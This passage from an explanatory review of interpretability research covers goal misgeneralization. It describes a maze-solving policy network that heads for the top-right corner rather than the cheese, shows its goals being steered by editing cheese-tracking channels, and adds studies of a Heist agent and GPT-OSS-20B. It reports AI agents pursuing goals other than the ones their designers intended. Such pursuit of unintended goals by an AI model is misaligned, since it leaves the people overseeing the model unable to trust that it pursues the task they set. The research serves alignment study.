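The objection is stronger when two descriptions predict the same choice in every possible room, as with the robot that seems to like holding red boxes, because no fact about its choices then makes one description right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

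They also doubt that looking inside an agent would settle the matter, since different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But raw weights are particularly hard to interpret, and other researchers have found more by examining a network's activity while it performs a task.

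### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* is the most detailed study of this kind on an agent with a misgeneralized goal. It examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese near the top right corner, in this case somewhere in a 5 × 5 region. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

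*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* began with the agent's choices in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the point where the paths separate, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

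The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because an agent that compared the two routes sensibly would consider only the number of steps. The researchers suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this effect is modest, since leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, compared with 75.9% when the distance between cheese and corner was left out.

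The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

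They compared this with replacing 11 other channels chosen at random. The table gives the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves across all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 channels that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the channels that track it. But replacing those channels had some effect even when the cheese didn't move, so they probably carry other information too.

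When the researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers in the layer to 5.5, in a channel that tracks the cheese, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, it was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These figures are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.65, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

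Other edits suggest that cheese and corner have partly separate influences. When the researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. The two edits also worked when combined. Adding the cheese difference did little to make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did little to make it avoid the corner.

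The study concludes that the network has several goals that depend on context. This challenges the identification argument's assumption that a single goal lies behind an agent's choices. In training, the cheese was usually a few squares from the corner, so going to the corner would not have earned full reward. Training therefore had not simply picked one of several goals that fitted the record perfectly.

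The internal evidence is also ambiguous, because a channel that tracks the cheese may represent where the cheese is rather than a goal of reaching it. Editing the channel would redirect the agent in either case, much as false information about the cheese's location would. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which is consistent with the edit changing what the agent perceived.

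Even when they looked inside the network, the researchers were still limited by their list of candidate goals. In the original blog post of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they say they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal and had dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and that the agent's goals were richer. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

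The researchers also analysed choices by networks trained with the cheese in regions of other sizes. Those trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right. All 13 networks trained with larger regions were less likely to reach cheese further from the corner. The pattern is therefore not limited to one network, although there was only one network for each size.

### Later studies of internal goals

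*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found many channels that signal a direction, such as up or right. These signals lead to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often lead to the top right when it is elsewhere. The error may therefore arise where the network turns information about the maze into a direction, even if earlier layers have located the cheese correctly.

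The Heist agent that collected the blue key first in 93% of trials, even without locks, had a different internal arrangement. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, found that the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels, instead of each key having its own. The activity of these channels was strongly negative in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit and rose towards zero as it collected each object.

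Setting the activity in some regions to zero made the agent avoid those regions every time, although nothing blocked its way. It avoided them whichever object was there, so these channels seem to mark places more than objects. This is better evidence than the results of forcing activity to particular levels, because most of those edits needed values far outside the normal range. An agent may respond to such extreme values in ways unrelated to how it normally chooses.

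Arghal and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The prompt told the model its goal, so the key looks like a cue from earlier training that competes with a new instruction.

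They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the model and the goal were but showed walls poorly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may come from errors in the model's internal picture of the grid. Some of this agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves. Across all moves, the reconstructed maps also explained the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did.

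Arghal and colleagues edited the model's internal activity to move the goal, but this changed the model's behaviour only when they edited every layer at once. Editing one layer at the points where the classifier had decoded the map had no effect. A classifier can therefore recover information from a place where changing that information doesn't affect what the model does.
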